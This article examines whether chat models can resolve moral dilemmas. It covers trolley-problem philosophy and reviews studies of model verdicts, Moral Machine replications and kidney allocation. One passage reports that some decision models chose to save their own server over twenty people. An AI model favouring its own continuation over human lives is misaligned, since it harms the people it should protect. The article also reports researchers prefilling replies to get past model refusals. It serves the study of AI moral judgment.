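# Can AI systems resolve ethical dilemmas? How chat models handle trolley problems and moral discussion

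## What a moral dilemma is and what it would mean to resolve one

A moral dilemma is a situation in which a person has moral reasons to do each of two things but cannot do both. People now bring such situations to chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These are large language models, programs trained to predict text, which developers have trained further to converse and follow instructions. Some users ask about a quarrel with a parent or a promise to a friend. Others enter a puzzle from a philosophy course to see how the model responds, and researchers do the same systematically, very often with the trolley problem. Philosophers have argued over that problem for almost sixty years without settling it, so it is a good case for examining what resolving a dilemma would involve.

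### The trolley cases

The trolley problem began as a side example in an argument about abortion. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. She compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless someone is punished for a crime. The real culprit is unknown, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one person would die instead of five, yet Foot expected her readers to say at once that the driver should steer towards the one man, and to be appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

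One explanation comes from the Catholic doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though he may not aim at it, either as an end or as a means. The driver foresees a death, but his plan does not require it and would still succeed if the man on the track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived. The judge's plan works only if the man dies. Foot had once found this explanation conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred one based on negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, and positive duties, which are duties to aid them. Negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would be injuring one man in order to aid others, and the driver's case does not show that this is permissible.

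Judith Jarvis Thomson, the American philosopher who named the problem in 1976, later replaced the driver with a bystander. In *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985), the driver has fainted, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto the side track. This is the switch case as most people now know it, and it poses a problem for Foot. A driver who does nothing kills five people by driving into them, whereas a bystander who does nothing lets five die. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander must not throw the switch, but Thomson felt that he may.

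The same paper contains the footbridge case, in which the agent stands on a bridge above the track, next to a man heavy enough to stop the trolley. Pushing him onto the track would save the five. Everyone Thomson asked about this case said that pushing him would be wrong.

The usual way to separate the two is by the distinction between means and side effects. Thomson considered testing for this by asking whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. He could at the switch but not on the bridge, where the man's body is needed to stop the trolley. But Thomson also gave a counterexample to this account. In her loop variant, the side track rejoins the main one, so the trolley would reach the five from the other side if the heavy workman on the side track did not stop it. His body is now needed to save the five as well, yet Thomson could not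 believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference.

Thomson's replacement was that the bystander shifts an existing threat from more people to fewer, and does so by turning a trolley, which does not in itself infringe anybody's rights. Toppling a man off a bridge does infringe his rights, even if he lands unhurt. Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain exactly this exemption. Her main argument for it was that it fitted her intuitions about the cases.

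*Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver, 2011) recounts that Thomson later changed her mind. In 2008 she concluded that people had been wrong to think the bystander may turn the trolley, which leaves no contrast with the footbridge case to explain. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, her argument adds a third option: the bystander can do nothing, turn the trolley onto one worker, or turn it onto himself. Sacrificing himself would be admirable, but he is not morally required to do it. If he declines, he may not sacrifice someone else instead. *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* (Simkulet, 2023) reports that Thomson thought this would be indecent. She held that if the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the worker when he could turn it onto himself, he also may not do so when he doesn't have that option.

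That last step looks like the weak one. The complaint against the bystander with three options is that he makes someone else die when he could have sacrificed himself, but with two options he can't sacrifice himself. A defender could answer that a man who would refuse the sacrifice should not impose it on someone else, whether or not he has that option. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a reply in the journal that published Shaver's note, calls the new position illuminating but mistaken. It also points out that Thomson had returned to Foot's solution, which she had become known for rejecting in her work on this problem.

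### Judging by outcomes and judging by duties

Consequentialists judge an action by its outcomes. In both the switch and bridge cases, acting kills one person and saves five, so they conclude that the agent should turn the trolley and push the man. A consequentialist might also want to count further effects, such as the effect on public trust if bystanders started pushing people off bridges, but the cases as written leave those out.

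Deontological judgement is based on duties, rights and prohibitions that good outcomes alone do not override. On the bridge this usually means not pushing, since the man has a right not to be thrown in front of a trolley, even to save five people. Deontologists disagree about the switch. Thomson argued on deontological grounds in 1985 that turning the trolley is permissible, and in 2008 that it is not.

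So the answer "turn the trolley" is very weak evidence of which kind of judgement produced it. Refusing to push is slightly stronger evidence, but it also needs careful interpretation. In an exchange with Kahane in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the psychologist Paul Conway argues that answers to dilemmas do not show whether ordinary people are deontologists or utilitarians (utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism), though they can help psychologists study the processes behind moral judgement. A researcher who calls a chat model "utilitarian" because of its trolley answers faces the same difficulty.

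An act can also be permitted without being required. Everyone Thomson asked about Foot's driver agreed that he may turn the trolley, but only some thought that he must. A question that offers only "turn" and "don't turn" hides this disagreement.

### Dilemmas in which every option is wrong

Philosophers call only some hard choices genuine moral dilemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines them as cases where the agent ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Plato's example of a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind fails the last condition, because protecting people from harm plainly outranks returning property. Jean-Paul Sartre's student is a harder case. He wants to join the Free French forces and avenge his brother, but he is also his mother's only consolation.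 The mother in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* is the hardest case. A guard at a concentration camp orders her to choose which of her two children will die, and both will die if she refuses. Ranking principles can't help her, because the same principle, that she should save her child, applies equally to both children.

Bernard Williams in 1965 and Ruth Barcan Marcus in 1980 gave the best-known argument that such dilemmas are real. On this argument, Sartre's student will feel guilt whichever option he chooses, and the guilt will be appropriate. Guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, so he does wrong either way. Philosophers use the term "moral residue" for the guilt that remains after the choice and any duty to apologise or make amends.

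Opponents reply that the argument is circular. Everyone agrees that the student should feel bad, but that feeling could be regret, which does not imply wrongdoing. In an example the encyclopedia borrows, an army medic must amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain, but she has done nothing wrong. Anyone who insists that the student should feel guilt is already assuming that he did wrong. Fives (2024) makes a related objection, that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed.

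Opponents of dilemmas also have an argument from logic. Suppose that someone ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both. Two further principles seem harmless. One is that "ought" implies "can", and the other, the agglomeration principle, is that a person who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do A-and-B. Together they imply that this person ought to do both and therefore can, which contradicts the initial supposition. To avoid the contradiction, Williams gave up agglomeration, and others gave up "ought implies can". Opponents of dilemmas instead deny that such conflicts occur; on their view, Sophie ought to save one child or the other, and does no wrong in doing so. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees with Williams that the conflicts are real but finds giving up agglomeration too crude, and would keep it subject to the condition that "ought" implies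 "can".

How much this matters depends on how strong a sense we give the word "wrong". Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, uses a strong sense, in which a genuine dilemma is one where whatever the agent does will be a proper ground for blame or guilt. Thomson (1985) suggested a weaker one. She thought that a bystander who turns the trolley wrongs the workman he kills but is permitted to do so, and that many of Williams's and Marcus's examples call for the same treatment. On this view, a moral residue remains even though the bystander may turn the trolley. Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, takes another middle position, treating the claim that there are no genuine dilemmas as an ideal to guide deliberation.

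The two camps agree that people often don't know which requirement takes priority. If a right answer always exists, a chat model that declines to pick a side has either failed to find it or not stated it. If Williams is right about a given case, a confident verdict that doesn't mention the requirement it leaves unmet would be worse than declining.

### No agreed answer key

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world a hundred philosophical questions, including both trolley cases. In the switch case, 63% accepted or leaned towards switching and 13% accepted or leaned towards not switching. In the footbridge case, 56% would not push, 22% would, and the remaining 22% gave another answer.

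Some respondents chose neither side at the switch. PhilPapers' *Trolley problem*, the results page for that question, lists 7.7% as undecided, 6.2% who think there is no fact of the matter and 5.1% who find the question too unclear to answer. A handful wrote in that switching is "permissible", which matches Thomson's "may". Among philosophers who answered both this survey and its 2009 predecessor, the largest swing on any shared question was towards not switching. Thomson's reversal, which appeared in 2008, may have contributed, but this is a guess because the survey did not ask for reasons.

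Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and it covered those who work or publish in English, so the percentages should be treated as approximate. The broad pattern would hold even if they were off by a good deal. Even if most philosophers agree on an answer, that does not make it correct. A researcher who marks "switch" as right and "don't switch" as wrong takes a side in an ongoing dispute, and would mark Thomson's later answer wrong.

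### Three things "resolve" can mean

In the weakest sense, resolving a dilemma means giving a verdict, such as "turn the trolley" or "stay with your mother." Researchers can test this easily by asking a model the same question many times, counting how often it gives a verdict and which one, and checking whether the verdict stays the same when the question is reworded. Flipping a coin also produces a verdict, so a high score here means little by itself.

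In a stronger sense, resolving a dilemma means reaching the correct verdict. Testing for that requires an independent standard of correctness, and for the trolley cases nobody has one that the other side would accept. In the PhilPapers survey, 26% of respondents rejected moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts to get right, and some of them would question the test itself. Researchers can instead use easier cases where nearly everyone agrees, like Plato's weapon, or ask experts to grade the reasoning but not the conclusion. Good results on either test would be evidence of moral performance, meaning morally appropriate outputs, but would not show whether the model produces them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

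In the third sense, a conversation resolves a dilemma if it helps the person who asked reach a decision they can justify, even if the model gives no verdict. Part of what troubles Sartre's student may be factual, such as how much difference one more soldier would make and what would become of his mother. A model that helped him identify these questions might do more good than one that told him to enlist. Evidence for this kind of resolution has to come from people. It includes what they believed before and after the conversation, whether they overlooked less, whether they can defend the choice to someone who disagrees, and whether they still stand by it months later. A change of mind is not sufficient, since a bad argument can also produce one.

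In practice, giving a verdict on a dilemma is different from helping someone think it through. A model's firm verdicts could leave its users worse at thinking, while a model that never takes a position could be very helpful to someone making up his mind.

### How a chat model arrives at an answer

Training starts with text prediction. The developer runs a huge amount of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The network can then plausibly continue almost any passage, including one that ends "so the bystander should". Trolley cases are common in this text. They appear in many textbooks and journals, and *Thought experiment 10* (Edmonds, 2025) describes how the problem spread beyond philosophy and became a meme. A fluent answer to the standard version may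 therefore reflect little more than exposure to earlier discussions of it.

After this stage, a network may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to answer. Typically, people write example replies for it to imitate, then people or other AI systems rate its own replies, and the developer adjusts the network to make replies like the highly rated ones more likely. If the raters or their guidelines favour balance on contested moral questions, this process can make the network more likely to hedge, which means setting out considerations without committing to a verdict.

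The model also usually receives instructions before the user's question, written by the developer or by a company building a product on the model. The user never sees these instructions, which might be to keep answers brief or to stay neutral on controversial topics. The same model can therefore answer the same dilemma differently in two apps.

The model generates its reply one token at a time, usually choosing each token partly at random. Suppose it must answer in one word and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. It will say "yes" about seventy times in a hundred, but someone who asks only once may get "no" and take it for the model's view. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, so 7 to 3 becomes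 49 to 9 and the model answers "yes" about 84% of the time. Near zero, it almost always answers "yes", although its underlying scores have not changed.

Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write intermediate text before the answer. The answer then depends partly on that text, so if the model has just listed the rights of the man on the bridge, "don't push" can become more probable. Anyone who reports a model's verdict on a dilemma should therefore specify the model, its instructions and temperature, whether reasoning was on, and how many times they asked.

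## What models choose when they must pick an answer

Researchers who want results they can count usually make a chat model pick one of a few fixed answers, such as "permissible" or "not permissible". This forced-choice format lets them compare dozens of models on thousands of questions. But the model can't reply, as some philosophers did in the PhilPapers survey, that a case is too unclear to answer or that there is no fact of the matter.

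In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, independent researcher Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model answered every scenario three times with reasoning mode on and three times with it off. Fifteen scenarios are trolley problems or close relatives. Another 25 cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the basic areas of moral concern in the psychological theory called Moral Foundations Theory. Ten are policy questions such as pandemic triage. The remaining 50 consist of ten cases in two wordings each and ten cases in three versions that change who the people are. Each answer had to include a yes-or-no judgement, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, a short justification, and the ethical theory the model was applying, chosen from a list of six.

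### The switch, the footbridge and the loop

All five models judged it permissible to pull the lever in the switch case, with and without reasoning mode, and all five labelled their reasoning utilitarian. In Madur's sample answers, Claude gave the lowest confidence, 3 out of 5, and three of the others gave 5. "Permissible" leaves open whether the bystander must pull the lever or only may. The people Thomson asked about Foot's driver disagreed on that question.

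In the footbridge case, only Gemini permitted pushing the stranger. The other four models forbade it and labelled their reasoning deontological, so they had changed theories since the lever case. A committed utilitarian would push the stranger. GPT-5.5's justification for pulling the lever had already included a non-utilitarian point, that the one worker, unlike people in some other trolley cases, is not used as a means.

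In the loop case, the side track rejoins the main one. Without reasoning mode, Claude and GPT-5.5 answered that turning the trolley onto the loop is wrong, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen answered that it is permissible. Across all three cases, Gemini's answers fit a rule of saving the most lives. Claude's and GPT-5.5's answers fit the principle that it is wrong to use a person's body as the means of saving others, which Thomson designed the loop case to challenge. DeepSeek and Qwen accepted the switch and the loop but not the footbridge, which was Thomson's position in 1985.

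These patterns don't establish that the models hold these positions, because each pattern is based on three answers and the models may be repeating positions from their training text. Madur acknowledges that he could not reliably tell whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out.

### How to measure agreement among five models

A simple way to measure agreement among five models is to count how many of their ten possible pairs give the same verdict. If all five give the same verdict, the count is 10 out of 10. If they split four to one, the four in the majority form six matching pairs, so the count is 6. In a three-to-two split, the three form three matching pairs and the two form one, so the count is 4, the lowest possible for a yes-or-no question.

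This count has a weakness. If nearly all answers are "permissible", two models will agree most of the time even if each answers at random. Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic that Madur relies on, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of pairs that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the answers at random. Alpha is 1 when everyone always agrees, 0 when they agree no more than shuffled answers would, and negative when they agree less than that.

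Alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.78 across the 100 scenarios without reasoning mode and 0.79 with it. All five models gave the same answer on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed, so the models must have split four to one on fifteen scenarios and three to two on six. In total, 96 of the 1,000 pairs of answers disagreed, or just under 10%. An alpha of 0.78 implies that about 44% of pairs would disagree if the answers were shuffled at random.

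On the 21 disputed scenarios, alpha was 0.08, which Madur describes as near chance. This low value follows almost entirely from how he picked the scenarios. Each has at least one dissenter, so at least 40% of the pairs disagree. Since "yes" and "no" were also about equally common in this group, alpha had to fall between roughly −0.2 and 0.2. Madur concedes that the contrast between the two groups is partly true by construction. He also writes that the disagreements are not mainly single outliers, but most of the 21 scenarios split four to one, with a single outlier.

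The disputed list includes the footbridge and the loop, a choice between a child and adults, the sale of body parts, flag desecration, consensual cannibalism, inheritance tax and three versions of a case about killing an abuser. The paper describes the list as dominated by questions that philosophers already contest, including torture in a ticking-bomb case, gene editing and autonomous weapons. But none of those three is among the 21 questions listed in the paper's appendix, where the only policy question is about AI companies racing each other at the expense of safety. So all five models gave the same answer on several notoriously divisive questions, at least without reasoning mode. When people consult two or three models as a check on each other, agreement among the models doesn't mean that the question is settled.

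### What reasoning mode changed

Reasoning mode seldom changed a verdict. Madur compared the majority verdict from each model's three answers in each mode. Claude and Gemini changed their verdict on 1% of scenarios, GPT-5.5 on 6%, DeepSeek on 8% and Qwen on 9%. The models changed the theory they named more often, on 9% to 19% of scenarios, so a model was more likely to keep its verdict and name a different theory than to change its verdict.

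With reasoning on, the average pair count on the disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7, and alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23. Agreement increased on ten of the 21, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. In four of the 79 scenarios that had been unanimous, one model now gave a different answer. Chance would produce some of these changes anyway, because asking again can easily raise agreement on scenarios chosen for their disagreement, while any change on the unanimous ones has to lower it.

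Madur is cautious about the size of the effect. A test on the pair counts gave a p-value of 0.026, meaning that if reasoning made no difference, a shift this large would occur about once in 38 tries. But his analysis contains around twenty comparisons, and among that many, one such result would not be unusual by chance. When he redrew the 21 scenarios at random many times to see how much the result depended on the particular selection, the change in alpha ranged from −0.05 to 0.36, so the true change may be zero.

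The amount of reasoning with "reasoning on" also varied widely between models. Claude wrote an average of 33 tokens of reasoning per answer, a sentence or two, while GPT-5.5 wrote 84, Gemini 532, DeepSeek 912 and Qwen 2,639. Claude's steady verdicts are therefore weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do, because the comparison is between no reasoning and hardly any. Gemini's comparison lacks a true no-reasoning baseline, because its "off" setting still allowed a minimal amount. The two models that wrote the most also changed their verdicts most often, but five models are too few to establish a pattern.

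Reasoning did best in the study on ten cases that vary who the people are. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's verdict changed between versions of the same case in three of the ten, and with reasoning in only one. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two inconsistent cases to one, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one. Madur concludes that reasoning is a sensible default where fairness matters, but two of the three models that improved did so by a single case. His example of inconsistency is also doubtful. DeepSeek permitted theft from a supermarket by an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days, and by a working-class parent whose pay was late, but not by a middle-class professional who was simply not paying. They differ in need as well as in class, and need is a good reason to treat them differently.

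Madur wrote all the scenarios himself, and no panel of ethicists checked them. They are in English and draw heavily on Western philosophy, and three answers per setting is a small sample. These limits make the overall agreement figure hard to generalise, because a different author could have raised or lowered it by including more or fewer easy cases. They cast little doubt on the finding that verdicts mostly stay the same when reasoning is switched on, because each model was compared with itself on the same questions.

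Few trolley results exist for models released since the summer of 2026. In *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem*, a post on a personal website, Landes (2026) tested fourteen systems in October. Most were "decision models", which return a choice with a probability attached and write no text. Twelve of the fourteen pulled the lever in most of the 24 wordings he tried. Most people make the same choice. In a survey he cites of about 70,000 web users in 42 countries, an average of 81% favoured diverting the trolley. Landes then put the system's own server on the side track and twenty people on the main one, in 48 versions of the question. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model that he reached through an interface for decisions, saved the people every time. Jev, the decision model that prompted the post, saved its server in 16 of the 48 versions, and one small model did so in 47. Hardly anyone would call this choice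 a dilemma, so saving the server counts as an error in a way that a footbridge verdict does not. It is unknown whether a chat model that can write out an answer would make the same errors.

### The Moral Machine

Individual trolley cases show which option a model picks but not how much weight each feature of the case carries. The Moral Machine, an online experiment whose results appeared in 2018, was built to measure those weights in people. Visitors decided what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when every option kills someone. For example, the car might hit two elderly pedestrians or swerve and kill a boy and a dog. The scenarios varied in nine features: the characters' species, age, sex, fitness, social status and number, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether sparing them required the car to swerve. The experiment collected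 about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The standard measure is the average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability that a group is spared when one feature changes and the others vary at random. Suppose respondents choosing between young and old people spare the young 75% of the time and the old 25%. The effect of youth is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which is about the effect measured in humans. An effect of 1 means respondents always spare the young, 0 means age makes no difference, and a negative effect means they tend to spare the old.

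The scenarios are easy to turn into text, so researchers can run the same experiment on language models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama that developers have since replaced. Most models answered 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios by choosing "Case 1" or "Case 2". The researchers calculated the nine effects for each model. To measure its distance from people, they squared the gap between model and human on each effect, added the squares and took the square root. A distance of 0.9 means a typical gap of 0.3 per effect.

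Like people, most of the larger models preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences were much stronger. Both effects were about 0.6 for people and above 0.9 for the GPT-4 versions. People slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers, with an effect of 0.1, whereas most GPT-4o versions were above 0.5. Claude 3 Opus and two other Claude models reversed some of people's preferences, tending to spare passengers over pedestrians, people of lower status over people of higher status, and the less fit over the fit.

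bin Ahmad and Takemoto describe the models as applying ethical principles with excessive rigidity. But a human effect of 0.6 is an average over millions of people who disagree with one another. Someone who saves the larger group every single time has an effect of 1, and nobody would call that person defective. A model that scores above 0.9 looks extreme beside the crowd and quite ordinary beside one consistent member of it. What makes it different from that one person is its reach, since the same model may answer the same question for millions of users.

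New versions did not reliably bring models' choices closer to people's. An early release of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers, with an effect of −0.7 for pedestrians, and a later release favoured pedestrians just as strongly. Claude Sonnet's choices moved closer to people's between versions 3 and 3.5, then slightly away again. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the distance from people's choices doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1. Developers were presumably not training for a particular balance between passengers and pedestrians, so these shifts are probably side effects of training for other things. Anyone who relies on tests of a model's moral choices would have to repeat them after an update.

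Model size had a more regular effect. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the experiment to 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. The distance between the models' judgments and people's was proportional to size raised to the power −0.10, so a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the distance by about 21%. Halving it takes a model roughly a thousand times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models, and large models also differed less from one another than small ones did.

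Models with extended reasoning made choices closer to people's than models without it, especially among the small models. Madur found that reasoning rarely changes a verdict, but both findings can hold because the studies measure different things. Small changes in how often a model picks each option over thousands of artificial car crashes can bring it noticeably closer to the human average, while its yes-or-no answer to the footbridge dilemma stays the same. After accounting for size and reasoning, Takemoto found that a model's release date made no detectable difference, but he advises caution because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025. He also had to use published estimates for the size of the GPT and Claude models because their developers don't disclose it.

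### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

Most of this testing was in English. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages. They wrote 460 short scenarios based on the Moral Machine, translated them with Google Translate, and presented each with its two options in both orders, which made 98,440 questions for each model. They kept six of the Moral Machine's nine features and recorded, for each, how often the model spared the expected group: humans, the larger number, women, the young, the fit and people of high status. The distance between a model's answers and human answers could range from 0 to 2.45, the square root of six.

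Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, came within 0.6 of the human answers, a typical gap of about 25 percentage points per feature. GPT-4o mini was the furthest away, mainly because its choices tended to be all or nothing. For instance, it spared humans over animals 100% of the time. The temperature setting probably contributed to this. Jin and colleagues set it to zero, so a model with only a mild preference for the human over the dog in every scenario would still spare humans 100% of the time. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because all 19 models had the same setting and Llama's answers were much more mixed.

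The same model could give different verdicts depending on the language of the question. Llama 3.1 70B, the closest model, was at a distance of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. It sometimes spared animals over humans in one group of languages, which included Georgian and Filipino, but never in the others. The researchers had expected the models to do worse in languages with few speakers, but found no such pattern. Llama's distance in Luxembourgish was 0.37, slightly lower than in Chinese. Machine translation may account for some of the variation, since an odd word choice in one language could change what the model was deciding. The researchers had people check the quality of the translations in 44 of the languages.

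GPT-3 declined or gave a generic reply to 12% of the questions, and newer models did so far more often, especially when the choice was between men and women. To get an answer, Jin and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply, ending with words to the effect that the car should save, and let the model finish the sentence. The results therefore show how models complete an answer that someone else has started. An ordinary user who asks whether the car should hit the man or the woman may well get a refusal.

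In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) asked nine models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, to choose among three people who differed only in traits such as age, race, sex, disability or looks. The models had to decide which one hitchhiker a driver picks up on a snowy night, which one swimmer a boat rescues, who must go over the side of a sinking balloon, and whom a car without brakes hits. They gave 50,400 answers in total, and every model favoured some groups over others. Models whose developers publish the parameters tended to favour marginalised groups, while closed commercial models tended to favour mainstream groups.

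A fair-minded person would want to answer these questions by drawing lots, but the format doesn't allow it. Each group's share also counts only the answers in which the model picked somebody, so refusals don't count in a model's favour. A systematic lean towards one race is still worth knowing about, since an unbiased guesser would spread its answers evenly. But the test can't show that a model would let race affect a decision when it had other information to use.

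### Two patients and one kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* by Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) does give models a way to avoid choosing. The researchers presented it in June 2026 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They asked models which of two patients should get a kidney that both need. The scenarios came from earlier studies in which members of the public had made the same choices, so the researchers could compare the models' answers directly with the public's. They tested nine models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now at least a generation old.

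In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When only age or only drinking differed, the models mostly chose as people did, for the younger patient or the lighter drinker. There was less agreement about dependents. Most people gave the kidney to the patient with more dependents, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer. People also disagreed with each other more than each model varied across repeated answers. Across the 14 scenarios, 17% of human choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of a model's choices, depending on the model.

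A second experiment used eight patient profiles that combined two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other problems, or skin cancer in remission). The models compared every profile with every other, 28 pairs in all. Several models in effect decided by a single trait and used the others only to break ties. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People usually put age first too, but they might pass over a younger patient who drank heavily and had had cancer.

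How troubling this is depends on whether DeepSeek really ignores everything but age, which the experiment could not show because the two ages were forty years apart. Someone who balances all three traits sensibly might still let a forty-year gap settle every case, and begin to trade age against health only when the gap was four or ten years. To find out, the researchers would have to narrow the gap and see whether DeepSeek's choices changed.

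A third set of scenarios included both easy and contested choices. Where one patient was better placed on every trait, more than 90% of people agreed on the choice, and so did the models. Where the traits favoured different patients and people were divided, most models often sided with the minority. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, and less to time spent on the waiting list. The models' choices in these cases leaned consequentialist, since years gained is a matter of outcomes and waiting time is a matter of fairness between patients.

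The researchers then added a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it regularly in nearly all the scenarios, but the models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than any other model, though still much less often than people. To test whether the wording was the reason, the researchers replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", but most models still picked a patient nearly every time.

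People choose the coin for more than one reason, so a model that doesn't choose it may not be overconfident, though the researchers largely read it that way. Some people may see that the two claims are equally strong, in which case a lottery is arguably the fairest method. Others may not want to be the one who decides. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), an article for Penn State's news service, quotes Hosseini, who led the study, suggesting the second reason. Declining to choose out of discomfort is not moral insight, and a model is no worse for not doing it. The more serious worry is that when the claims are equal, a model that always names a patient gives the doctor or the family no sign that the case was close.

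The team also tried to reduce the difference by training four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of which included the coin. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% of held-out human choices to predicting 77%. The trained models also began to flip coins, roughly as often as people did but mostly in different cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped.

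Dickerson and colleagues take up the objection that it is unfair to compare one model with a crowd. They reply that if a hospital or a website puts the same question to one system again and again, patients will experience the spread of that system's answers, so it makes sense to compare that spread with the spread of human judgement without treating the model as a population. This is a good reply where a single model makes or steers many decisions. It doesn't follow that the model should answer at random in human proportions, giving the kidney to the heavier drinker in 17% of cases because 17% of people would. Patients in identical situations would then get different treatment for no reason anyone could give them. A model could reflect the disagreement more usefully by stating it alongside a verdict, but a test that accepts only "Patient A", "Patient B" or a coin flip can't detect this.

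### Agreeing with people and being right

The Moral Machine studies and the kidney study score a model by how closely it matches human answers, and the score depends a good deal on how researchers measure the match. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises work led by Matthew Grizzard and published in *Scientific Reports*. His team asked GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model to predict how people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and compared the predictions with the average ratings of 940 people. The predictions correlated highly with the human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

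Both can be true because correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not how far apart they are. Suppose people rate three acts −1, 0 and 1 on a scale from very wrong to very good, and a model predicts −3, 0 and 3. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the model has rated a minor fault as a grave wrong. ChatGPT made broadly this kind of error. It tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. If someone asked it how serious a small lie to a friend was, it could correctly rank the lie as less serious than murder and still greatly overstate how wrong it was.

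Even an exact match would only show that a model reproduces what people think. People in the Moral Machine preferred saving those of high status over those of low status, with an effect of about 0.3, and the fit over the unfit, with an effect of about 0.2. A model that matched people on everything else but gave no weight to status or fitness would be at a distance of √(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.36, from the human answers. That is more than half the distance of the closest model in the 52-model study, and the model would be penalized for treating a homeless person's life as equal to an executive's. The German ethics code for automated driving, as bin Ahmad and Takemoto note, calls for equal treatment regardless of such characteristics, so a car that followed the code would score as misaligned. Jin and colleagues say that the human data describe how people respond and don't prescribe how a system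 should act.

Majority opinion counts for more on questions of public policy than on philosophical puzzles like the trolley problem. Kidneys for transplant are a shared resource, and the people who may one day need one should be heard on how doctors allocate them. That includes the 17% in the minority, and a hospital's ethics committee would want to debate some of the majority's preferences, such as giving patients lower priority for past drinking, before adopting them.

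## Whether the answers hold when the wording, the format or the user's stance changes

Most of the verdicts in the previous section came from one wording of each question. If a model gives the opposite verdict when someone rewords the question, its first answer depended partly on the phrasing, and a user who phrased it differently would have got different advice. Researchers test for this with perturbations, which are changes to a question's wording, viewpoint or format that should leave the moral issue the same, and count how often the verdict changes. It is often debatable whether a given change does leave the moral issue the same.

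### Answering "no" both ways

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the technology news site 404 Media gives the example of being on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The question can be worded as whether you leave the call to help, or as whether you stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both versions means deciding neither to leave nor to stay, which is impossible.

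A model that answers "no" to both "should I act?" and "should I refrain?" contradicts itself if the user wants to know what to do, as people who ask for advice usually do. But "should" can also mean "must", and answering "no" to both "must I turn the trolley?" and "must I leave it alone?" is consistent. Together, those answers give Thomson's 1985 view that the bystander may do either.

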